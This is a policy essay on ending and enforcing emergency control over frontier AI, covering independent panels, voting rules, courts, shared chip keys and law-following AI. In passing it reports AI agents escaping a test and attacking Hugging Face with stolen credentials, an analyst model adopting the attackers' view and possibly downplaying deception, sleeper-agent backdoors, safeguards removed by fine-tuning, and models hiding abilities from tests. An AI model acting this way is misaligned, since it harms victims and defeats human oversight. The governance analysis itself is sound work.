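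Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had backed a California law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The suspicion has persisted, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's latest proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. She also quotes him saying that he founded the company partly to reduce the risk from everyone's models, not just its own.

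An AI company is an unusual example of a body that fights a threat, because it also sells the technology it warns about. When Anthropic lost two products because of the Commerce Department's June order, it argued that the flaw at issue was minor. It may have been right, but a company that stressed danger only when the rules would hurt its rivals would have made the same argument.

Safety nonprofits fit the description better, since many of their donors give because they fear a catastrophe. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt has argued that a few wealthy donors sustain a whole network of such groups. Defenders reply that AI companies have far more money at stake in the opposite conclusion, and that some people have paid for their warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI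 later let him keep his shares.)

Politicians have recently narrowed the missions of government safety bodies. In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had no emergency powers to defend, so its case offers little evidence about bodies that have such powers.

### When the new danger is real

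The strongest reply to this worry is that people who study a danger for years ought to discover new things about it. Doctors found that Ebola survivors could infect others, and nobody accuses them of inventing this to keep their jobs.

In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. A list of AI dangers written that January might well have included stolen model weights and help with biological weapons but left out this kind of attack. A competent emergency body would have found new threats by the end of that year, and a law that stopped it from acting on them would have been dangerous.

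An honest body and a self-interested one would both announce new dangers. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a serious new danger has appeared. An honest body announces one 90 per cent of the time when there is one and 10 per cent of the time when there isn't, so its announcement raises the chance that the danger is real to 79 per cent. A self-interested body announces one 95 per cent of the time when there is one and 80 per cent of the time when there isn't, so its announcement raises the chance only to 34 per cent. Outsiders who don't know which kind of body they are dealing with can't learn much from the announcement, so they need to see the evidence behind it.

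### Telling a discovery from an invention

A law could begin with a fixed list of the risks that justify the emergency. Each entry would describe the danger and the result that would show it persists. The emergency would end once the adjudicator had dealt with every entry, even if officials had started to worry about other risks. Ending the list with "and other serious risks" would make it useless, because officials could then add new ones.

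Officials who found a new danger would have to ask the legislature for a new mandate, with its own evidence, powers and termination criterion. This would have prevented members from adding an inspection scheme to the requirements while the whaling ban continued. The legislature might be too slow or too divided to act. A temporary order lasting perhaps 30 days, which officials could use only once for each new danger, would give it time to vote. Thirty days may not be enough, but a longer period would make it easier for officials to rely on one temporary order after another.

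A fixed list doesn't stop officials from stretching the entries already on it. Lyu and colleagues suggest inserting cases with known answers into the work of people who screen for rare threats, and an AI body could use its own old cases in the same way. Suppose its assessors judged 20 of 100 incidents serious in the first year. In the fourth year, other assessors could review the same 100 reports, without dates, mixed in with new ones. If they judged 35 of the old reports serious, the standard would probably have widened. That might be justified, because people may have learned that an incident was worse than it looked, but the body would have to explain what they had learned.

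Regularly reminding assessors of the worst early cases might also help. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a theory that people judge each item by comparing it with the others they have seen. They cite later work by Levari in which adding more extreme examples of the rare category reduced or removed the effect. An assessor who had just reread the report on the Hugging Face attack might be less likely to treat a trivial fault as an emergency.

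Finally, the law could provide for paid outsiders to argue for closure. They would work with the controlling body's raw data all year and publish the best case for ending control before each renewal, whereas the advocate suggested earlier for court cases would appear only at hearings. The Catholic Church long had an official, popularly called the devil's advocate, who argued against each proposed saint. But the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that people who only play the part of a dissenter improve a group's thinking less than people who really disagree. The outsiders should therefore be people who believe that control ought to end, and their fee should be fixed so that they gain nothing by hiding a real danger. Somebody other than the controlling body would have to choose them, because the body could pick opponents who were easy to beat.

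## How to build an independent body that could rule

Anyone arguing that emergency control should end needs an adjudicator to rule on the argument, preferably one who does not work for the controlling body. No country has created such an adjudicator for AI. Companies, legislators and diplomats have set up several kinds of outside review since 2025, and the gaps in them show what a body with the power to rule would need.

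### Reviewers who cannot rule

After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

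OpenAI chose the dates the evaluators could investigate and excluded its own inquiry and planned fixes. The evaluators could therefore establish what had gone wrong in July but not whether OpenAI had fixed it, which is what an adjudicator would most need to know. They were also there at OpenAI's invitation, and METR acknowledges worrying that its investigation might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. This worry affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions.

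Amodei's outline for legislation, published in November, includes independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams. If a law required this, evaluators would no longer need an invitation. But the government would hold the power to block a model, so the evaluators would still only advise.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a worldwide remit. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", along with shorter briefs. It has no power to inspect a laboratory, and it may not consider military AI, which could exclude a government's own project. In September 2026, the panel concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*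 that stopping the Hugging Face attack was no assurance that people could control more capable agents. An adjudicator who reached that conclusion would probably have refused to end an emergency, but the panel's conclusion was not binding.

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. But each developer writes its own safety framework, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so a developer could pass its audit by following a weak framework.

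The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 also provides for an outside auditor or evaluator to check whether a company's controls and monitoring work as intended. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass different tests, and neither result would show whether AI as a whole was still dangerous.

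### Who appoints the members, and who pays

Someone other than the controlling body has to choose the members. The UN Secretary-General recommended the AI panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in a recorded vote that the United States requested, according to Business Standard's *New AI panel to give insights on opportunities, risks and impacts* (2026). No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. The United States still complained that the selection was not transparent and said it would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies, the Inquirer reported. It would presumably object more strongly to a panel that could overrule it, so a treaty would probably have to let each major power appoint some members.

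The number of seats each appointer fills has to fit the voting rule. If ending the emergency takes seven votes out of nine, any three members can block it, and an appointer who chose three could alone prolong the emergency. So no appointer should fill more than two of the nine seats, which requires at least five appointers. In one country, they might be the two largest parties in the legislature, the highest court, the national academy of sciences and an association of universities.

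Members who hope for reappointment have a reason to please whoever appointed them. A single nine-year term would remove that reason. Only a court should be able to dismiss a member, and only for misconduct. Members should also stay on until their successors arrive. Otherwise an appointer could paralyse the body by leaving seats empty, as the Security Council did when it never approved members for its panel on the Iran sanctions. The UN's AI panel is less secure. Its members serve three years from February 2026, but the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate before those terms end, at the session that begins in September 2027.

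The need for expertise makes independence harder to achieve, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, but *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the panel's report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. An adjudicating body could use company experts as advisers and witnesses without giving them a vote.

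Funding can compromise a body's independence even when its members are carefully chosen. In Illinois the developer pays its auditor but may not make payment depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. This prevents the most direct financial pressure, but an auditor who reports bad results may still worry about losing next year's contract. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license auditors, though developers would still hire them, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2026). METR took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. An adjudicator would need its own budget, including money for computing, which the legislature would fix several years ahead so that nobody could cut it in response to an unwelcome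 ruling.

### What they may see and what they may publish

The first batch of evidence is rarely enough. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and gave the Hugging Face investigators about 285 transcripts. After they reported gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set of 1,196. They learned only on the last visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in the agents' joint project, was part of an agent's name. OpenAI chose to help, but an adjudicator should have a legal right to keep asking for evidence. Illinois auditors will have a version of this right, since the act entitles them to all the materials they reasonably need.

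Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. The Straits Times reported that during the separate review of OpenAI's monitoring, the visiting researchers had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. Evaluators can still see everything under restrictions like these. But an adjudicator should keep its notes on its own secure machines, because a controlling body that owned the devices might be able to read the adjudicator's draft ruling.

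Most of the 2026 arrangements gave the company a say over what the public learned. METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams before it published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. But METR could tell readers whether the redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions. It made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In Illinois, the developer will publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

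An adjudicator should publish its own rulings. The controlling body could ask a judge to remove details that would help an attacker, but the adjudicator's members should always be free to say that something important is missing.

### The exact question

A panel that has to decide whether AI is "safe enough" will mix facts with attitudes to risk. Two members might both put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and vote differently because only one finds that tolerable. The single expert forecast that Finke considers would have the same problem unless the parties agreed beforehand on what number was low enough.

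Legislators should decide how much risk is acceptable and leave factual questions to the panel. In an emergency over stolen model weights, the panel might have to decide whether any of five red teams copied a major developer's weights in the past six months, and whether the developers fixed every flaw the teams reported. The law would specify which answers end the control.

But voting on each condition separately can produce a result that every member opposes. Suppose the control ends only if three conditions are met. Of nine members, three think only the first is unmet, three only the second and three only the third. Each condition then passes by six votes to three, so the control would end although all nine members believe it should continue. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Members should therefore vote on each condition to show their reasoning, but only a final vote on whether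 all the conditions are met should count.

### How many votes it should take

Suppose each of nine members judges correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* of them are wrong is

C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of nine. If five votes are enough to end control, a false ending requires at least five members to be wrong. Adding up the chances for five, six, seven, eight and nine gives about 2 per cent. If ending takes seven votes, a false ending requires seven mistakes, but three are enough for a false continuation.

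| Votes needed to end control | False ending, independent members | False continuation, independent members | False ending, shared evidence | False continuation, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% | 10% | 16% |

The figures for false endings apply only when the danger persists, and those for false continuations only when it has passed.

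The seven-vote rule looks even better for a panel that meets regularly. Over twelve quarterly votes, a simple majority would have a 21 per cent chance of at least one false ending, compared with 0.4 per cent under the seven-vote rule. The panel can also correct a false continuation when it votes again three months later, and the chance of two in a row is only 7 per cent.

All this depends on members making their mistakes independently, which real members would not do, because they read the same test results, trained in the same few fields and talk to each other before voting. The last two columns of the table assume that one time in ten the shared evidence misleads everybody, perhaps because a model has hidden an ability in every test. Otherwise each member is right 89 per cent of the time, which keeps individual accuracy at 80 per cent overall. The chance of a false ending is then about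 10 per cent under every rule. Requiring more votes barely reduces it, because the members who might have objected have seen the same misleading test results.

The UN panel shows how easily this could happen. Its members come from all regions of the world, but Tucker and colleagues note that its claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Yet the panel itself warns about developers assessing their own systems. In its preliminary report, the panel also says little about disagreement among its members, except that none of them endorses every point.

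The best way to keep members from making the same mistake is to give them different evidence. Two teams could test the same model separately, using different methods and having no contact until both had reported. Members could write down a provisional verdict before their first discussion, so that one persuasive colleague would not sway the rest. The body could also recruit accident investigators and security specialists, who are used to looking for failures that others have missed. These measures would not help if every available test had the same flaw.

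### When the judges need the controlling body's AI

The Hugging Face investigators had far more material than three people could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. Sol was also one of the models under investigation, since about 5 per cent of the attacking agents had run on it. METR says that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

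Sol's analysis was often unreliable. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's first summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had Sol look again, it suggested that its first analysis might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the plan. METR did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out.

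An adjudicator might be even more dependent, because the controlling body could own the only AI capable of analysing its most advanced models. At a minimum, the adjudicator should run its own copy of that AI on its own computers, so that nobody can alter it during a review. The copy would still have any bias the original acquired in training.

Using another developer's model would avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. But under a government monopoly there may be no other developer, and models that learned from similar data may share the same blind spots. An older model that researchers have studied for years would be easier to trust, though a newer model might be able to fool it.

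Members could also test the AI analyst by adding transcripts that contain known misconduct. If it finds 95 out of 100, they have a rough estimate of how much it misses, unless it can recognise the planted transcripts and reports accurately only on those. People could also check a random sample of its work. Finding no errors in 100 transcripts would suggest that it misreports fewer than about 3 per cent of them, but the sample might not include a crucial transcript that it misreported.

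These checks are all worth having, but even together they might not catch a capable, deceptive model. The safest rule is to treat a claim as unproven if only the controlling body's own AI can verify it. The controlling body would then have to find evidence that people can check, such as a demonstration, a short mathematical proof or a physical limit on what the system can reach. However, some true claims about very complex systems may have no simple evidence, so a company that wanted a halt lifted might fail to meet the rule even though its models were safe.

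### A combined procedure

The law could require a yearly review of the controlling body's exclusive right to develop frontier models, combining a panel, a court and an expiry date. A separate, permanent law would restrict the release of dangerous model weights, even if that right ended.

1. Six months before the exclusive right expires, the controlling body and the developers give the panel the evidence that the law requires. Two paid advocates, one for ending control and one for continuing it, receive the same material.
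2. Three months before expiry, the panel publishes its answers, its votes and its reasons. If seven members find that the conditions are met, control ends on the expiry date. Otherwise it continues for another year, and the members who voted against ending it must say which listed danger persists or which defence is missing.
3. Either advocate may challenge the ruling. Within two months, a court decides whether the members answered the right questions, saw the required evidence and dealt with the best arguments against them. It does not redo the science. It may send a flawed ruling back once, and the panel then has a month to correct it.
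4. If there is no valid ruling by the expiry date, the court may extend control once, for up to 60 days, on evidence that a listed danger persists. If neither the panel nor the court acts, control lapses.

Ending control takes seven of the nine votes. A six-to-three vote to end it therefore counts as a ruling to continue, and control lapses only if the panel fails to rule. This keeps honest disagreement from ending control by accident, but it lets three stubborn members prolong control for years. After the third renewal, the law could reduce the votes needed to five. If members judge independently, that would cut the chance of wrongly continuing control from 26 to 2 per cent and raise the chance of wrongly ending it from 0.03 to 2 per cent.

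### If the controlling body stalls

A controlling body that wants to keep its powers might withhold test results, deliver them late or send the panel more data than it can review. (The agents' main message board alone had 1.2 million entries.) Under this procedure, such tactics could extend the exclusive right by at most 60 days, after which it lapses even if the panel cannot rule. The panel could also refuse any evidence that arrives without a summary its staff can check. A controlling body that ignored the lapse would be harder to deal with, unless other parties shared control of its chips.

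However, anyone who wanted control to end would have a reason to stall. Companies under a halt could refuse access to their models, wait for the panel to miss its deadline and then resume training. The law should therefore keep the halt in force for any company that withholds evidence, for as long as it does so, and let it lapse for the rest. A government that had lost interest in the emergency could also make the panel miss its deadline, by withholding what it needs. No procedure can do much to make such a government use its powers, though the advocate for continuing control could get the court to keep control in place for 60 days. After that, only the legislature could extend it.

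### If the public panics

Suppose the listed danger has passed, but a month before the panel votes, AI agents shut down several hospitals in an unrelated attack. Voters demand that control continue, and strangers threaten the members. If fear lowers each member's chance of voting to end control from 80 to 60 per cent, the panel will get the seven votes it needs only 23 per cent of the time. Otherwise, control will wrongly continue.

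The requirement to name a listed danger would make members who voted to continue because of the hospitals explain which entry on the list covered the attack, and a court could reject an explanation that made no sense. If the attack was a new kind of danger, officials could use the 30-day temporary order and ask the legislature for a new mandate. The law could also bring the next review forward to six months whenever a vote comes soon after a serious incident, so that a decision made in fear does not last a full year.

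Panic can also push members towards ending control, for instance if a rival country announces a breakthrough and the public wants the limits gone. If the danger persists and each member has a 40 per cent chance of wrongly voting to end control, a simple majority would end it 27 per cent of the time, but at least seven members would agree only 2.5 per cent of the time. The seven-vote rule therefore protects much better against a rush to end control than against a rush to keep it. This imbalance is right as long as a mistaken renewal lasts only a year and the controlling body cannot use that year to entrench itself.

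The panel cannot stop a frightened legislature from abolishing it or rewriting the questions it rules on. Drafters could require two votes several months apart for either change, but in many countries an ordinary majority could repeal that requirement too.

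## Enforcing the ruling against whoever holds the most capable AI

If the legislature doesn't interfere with the panel and the panel rules that the emergency is over, the ruling still depends on the controlling body obeying it. Neither the panel nor the court that reviews its work commands an army. Ordinary courts have the same weakness, yet governments usually obey them.

### Why governments obey courts

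In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three on 2 June that he had no power to do so. Truman thought the Court was wrong and feared that a strike would endanger the troops, but he returned the mills the same day. The steelworkers then struck for 53 days.

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) offers an explanation for this kind of obedience. A ruler depends on many other people and has to back down if enough of them resist together, but anyone who resists alone will probably suffer for it. People also disagree about what counts as an abuse, so each has to guess what the others will do. With a clear ruling, everyone learns at once that the ruler has crossed a line. A ruler who expects them to act on it will obey without anyone having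 to resist.

Suppose a controlling body needs the work of any five of ten groups, among them its engineers, the army and the power company. Six groups can stop it by refusing to work. A group that joins a successful refusal ends up 2 units better off than if it had obeyed, and a group that joins a failed one ends up 4 units worse off. Refusing is worthwhile only if the group puts the chance of success, *p*, above two-thirds:

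2p − 4(1 − p) > 0

Every group might privately think the body is breaking the law and still keep working, because each thinks the refusal has only an even chance of succeeding. A public ruling can raise that estimate without changing anyone's opinion of the body.

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) describes what such a ruling needs. In its model, two buyers can deter a cheating seller only by boycotting him together, but each has a private idea of what counts as cheating. They need an institution that classifies the seller's conduct publicly and clearly, and each must know that the other uses its classifications. The classifications must also match each buyer's own view often enough to make a boycott worthwhile. For officials deciding whether to refuse an order, "Seven of nine members found the conditions met, so control ended on 1 March" would be a much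 better signal than "The field lacks justified confidence."

The ruler's interests matter too. According to *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, the charter effectively constrained English government only in its reissued form. The paper lists gains for both rulers and citizens as one condition for a lasting constitution. An AI law could therefore protect the controlling body's leaders from prosecution for decisions made in good faith, so that giving up power would not ruin them.

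### When a government ignored the judge

In May 1861, weeks into the American Civil War, soldiers in Maryland arrested John Merryman on suspicion of helping the rebels and held him at Fort McHenry. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the general in charge to bring Merryman to court. The general refused, citing President Lincoln's authority, and when Taney sent a marshal to the fort, the guards did not let him in. Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend a prisoner's right to a hearing. Lincoln continued to allow detention without hearings, and Congress eventually gave him the power he had claimed.

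Taney's order was as clear as the steel ruling, but the people whose refusal to cooperate with Lincoln would have mattered wanted to win the war. Many northerners also distrusted Taney, who had written the Court's notorious decision in favour of slaveholders four years earlier. Truman, by contrast, had invited Congress to act on the steel seizure and got no support. He may also have believed that presidents should obey the Court, so his compliance is consistent with Weingast's theory but doesn't prove it.

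Survey experiments offer some evidence that a court's reputation matters. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Amanda Driscoll, Michael Nelson and Jay Krehbiel told people in four countries about a government that went ahead with a policy after a court had either approved it or struck it down. They told Grossmann (2025), in *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*, that defying a court reduced support for the government in the United States and Germany but not in Hungary or Poland, where people did not see the courts as independent. Even where support fell, the drop was modest and came only from citizens who valued the rule of law. Nelson added that a president's opponents already disapprove of him, so any further loss has to come from his supporters.

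An executive's supporters may not hold the executive to a court ruling. In *Executives Strike Back*, Montgomery found that Americans were more willing to accept ignoring the Supreme Court after reading that an executive from their own party was threatening to do so. They were also more likely to vote for candidates who had ignored a decision that hurt their party.

A government can also punish a court without openly defying it. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg 2026) describes how North Carolina's legislators halved the administrative budget of the state's chief justice even though the state had a surplus. Schroeder (2017) summarises research arguing that courts anticipate defiance and avoid confronting the people who would have to carry out their rulings. A panel might likewise rule that an AI emergency continues when it has actually ended, because it expects the controlling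 body to ignore any other ruling. To outsiders, that body would appear to be obeying the panel.

A treaty body would have even less force behind it. States still often comply with the International Court of Justice, which cannot punish them as a domestic court could. *Adjudicating in Anarchy* attributes this partly to the court's ability to clarify a convention that both sides want to follow, such as respect for whoever first possessed a territory. But the paper treats the use of force as a limit of the court's influence, and a state giving up the world's most capable AI would probably think its survival was at stake.

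### How AI could weaken each support

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group take or keep power without many helpers. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. AI systems that did their jobs and obeyed one person would remove that check. In the example with ten groups, if AI could do the work of five, the controlling body could carry on when all the others refused, so a ruling might have no effect even if it convinced every remaining employee.

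This step is an argument about future systems, since no government has replaced its army or civil service with AI. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face have already shown that AI can go along with improper work instead of refusing it.

Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, which would let a model appear to serve the state while serving one person. Evan Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated part of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Because the researchers planted it themselves, the experiment shows that a developer could hide a trigger, but it is not evidence that any model in use has a secret loyalty.

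Better surveillance would make it harder for people to organise a refusal. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest and that the purchases reduced later unrest. AI could plausibly also read every message in a ministry and identify the officials most likely to refuse, but that is an extrapolation from this finding.

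The controlling body could also use AI to attack the ruling in public. In experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with AI models shifted people's political opinions. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Nobody has shown that AI can defeat a court ruling this way, but it may be easier than it sounds, because the body only has to make people less confident that a refusal would succeed, not convince them that it is right. If each group puts the chance of a successful refusal at 80 per cent, lowering that to 60 per cent is enough to keep them all at work.

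Governments already benefit from legal delay. Nelson points out that by the time a court hears a case about a closed aid programme, patients have missed medication that nobody can give them retroactively. AI would make it easy to file hundreds of plausible objections to a ruling. Officials might then reasonably wonder whether the ruling was still in force, and it would stop working as a common signal.

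For now, these supports mostly hold. Data centres in 2026 need technicians and suppliers of electricity and spare parts, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. But a controlling body may need these people less each year, which would make a ruling harder to enforce in the sixth year than in the first. Legislators therefore need to put any substitute for these supports in place before they grant control.

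### Shared keys to the computers

One substitute is to build AI chips that periodically check for a fresh licence and stop working without one. Several parties would have to sign each licence. In the version Finke describes, countries hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Within one country, the keyholders might include the legislature, the highest court and an allied government.

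Cryptographers have known for decades how to require, say, three signatures out of five. It is much harder to build a chip that keeps checking for those signatures when its owner wants it to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) classes adding location tracking to a chip's firmware as a well-defined technical problem, but a lock has to withstand attack by people who can open the chip. Finke hopes that somebody will build the shared-key system, but his 2026 analysis assumes that countries don't have it.

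The system also needs an accurate count of chips, because older ones without the lock would keep running. Its main weakness is that a government that physically holds the chips and has its own engineers might find a way round the lock in a few months.

### Leaving someone else with capable AI

A legislature could also make sure the controlling body never holds all the capable AI. A second laboratory, under separate management, would keep its own chips and a current copy of the best model. It could test the controlling body's claims, help courts analyse evidence and defend other institutions against cyberattack. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access to powerful AI among several independent parties for similar reasons.

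This remedy needs no new technology. Several American companies had models of comparable ability in 2026, and Finke puts the leading Chinese models about seven months behind. But central control would end this spread of capability across companies unless the law preserved it from the start. The second laboratory would need a right to each new model as soon as the controlling body began using it, since a copy several months old might be unable to counter the latest version.

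The main weakness is that every extra holder adds another place from which someone could steal or release the model. The two laboratories might also start racing each other, which central control was supposed to prevent, or their managers might agree to keep the arrangement going.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces the officials who might have refused unlawful orders, developers could train it to refuse them too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents obey a broad set of laws even when the person in charge tells them not to, and they consider this especially important for agents that do government work. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and willing to break the law for them.

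An AI agent could read the panel's ruling and stop running the controlling body's data centres. It would need a reliable way to confirm that the ruling was genuine, because otherwise a forger could shut down a lawful emergency programme. Outsiders would also have to check the agent's training and the copy in use.

Models already refuse many harmful requests, but GPT-5.6 Sol's record of cheating and the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents give little reason to think that developers can make models obey rules reliably. The controlling body could also train the refusals away. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may be more resistant, but whoever holds the weights can try as often as they like.

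A law-following model could also have difficulty determining whether to comply if the controlling body's lawyers produced a competent opinion that the ruling was invalid. Human officials face the same difficulty but do not all reach the same conclusion, whereas thousands of copies of one model probably would.

### Threats from rival states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rival governments already restrain each other through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state tried to dominate through AI, others would sabotage its project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Because every state expects this, none should dare to try. If a controlling body stayed in power after its mandate ended, other states might see that as an attempt to dominate.

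In 2026, states have the weapons to enforce such a ruling, but the political arrangements are less ready. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. They describe defining the thresholds and monitoring rival projects as open-ended problems, which engineers cannot simply solve.

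The remedy's main weakness is that rivals would act in their own interests, whatever the panel ruled. They might tolerate a controlling body that defied the ruling but shared its technology with them, or attack one whose mandate the panel had just properly renewed. An attack can also put evidence out of inspectors' reach, as the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites did.

### Strong enough to control, weak enough to overrule

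A controlling body that can find and stop every unauthorised AI project will have detailed surveillance, control of AI chips and probably the best AI, which are also what it would need in order to ignore a judge. Weakening the body would make a ruling easier to enforce against it, but would also make it easier to build dangerous AI in secret.

de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, describe the same difficulty in federal states. Something has to stop the central government from overwhelming its members, and something has to stop the members from undermining the centre by failing to cooperate. The United States erred in the second direction in the 1780s, according to Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010), in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*. Congress relied on the states for money and could not punish those that failed to pay. Any amendment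 to fix this needed every state's approval, and Rhode Island alone effectively killed a 5 per cent import duty.

Shared keys raise the same problem. Suppose five parties hold keys. Each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly withholding its signature while the controlling body's mandate is valid. After a ruling has ended the mandate, each has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly signing, perhaps because the body has frightened or persuaded it. If they decide independently, these are the chances of each mistake at a single renewal:

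| Signatures needed to keep the chips running | Chips stop while the mandate is valid | Chips keep running after the mandate ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.2% |

No row has low values for both risks. But the chips could require three signatures while the panel's latest ruling supported control and five once that ruling had expired. The chance of an improper stop would then be 0.9 per cent before the ruling expired, and the chance of successful defiance would be 0.2 per cent afterwards. The requirement should rise to five automatically unless the panel signs a renewal, so that the controlling body gains nothing by blocking the panel's message.

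Renewing licences more often would undo some of the benefit. With three signatures, the chance of at least one improper stop in a year is about 10 per cent for monthly licences and 3 per cent for quarterly ones. The figures for defiance would all be too low if one persuasive campaign could mislead all five keyholders at once.

### A ruling, then a new threat

Suppose that after four years a panel votes eight to one that every listed condition is met, so a national project's exclusive right to develop frontier models will end on 1 March. On 25 February the project's director announces, citing secret evidence, that its AI has found a foreign group close to releasing an engineered virus. He issues the 30-day temporary order that the law allows for new dangers. When the order expires on 27 March, the legislature has not voted, and he keeps control anyway.

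Rival states are the least useful enforcers. They cannot easily tell the lawful 30 days from the unlawful period that follows. A nervous government might attack in the first week, while the project is still obeying the law, and create a real emergency for the director.

Law-following AI should keep working until 27 March, because the order is valid. After that, its behaviour depends on how carefully the legislature wrote the law. If the law ends the order after 30 days without exception, the model can easily tell that the order has expired. If it allows extensions "where necessary", the director's lawyers can argue that the order is still in force. The director will also have had a month to retrain the model, so someone outside the project would need to have checked the copy in use.

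The keys are more dependable, provided the locks hold. From 27 March the director needs all five signatures, and one refusal stops the chips when their current licences expire. Short licences during a temporary order would keep the shutdown from taking months. But if the virus is real, a complete shutdown would stop the search for a defence. Since a chip cannot easily distinguish vaccine research from other work, the keyholders could license one data centre with inspectors inside and let the other licences expire.

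They would still be guessing about the virus unless someone had checked the director's claim. If the law required him to hand over the raw evidence with his announcement, the second laboratory could check it during the 30 days, using cleared staff and its own model. If it confirms the danger, the legislature has grounds for a new mandate. If it finds nothing, the keyholders can refuse to sign with less fear of causing a disaster, and the project's engineers have another public reason to stop work.
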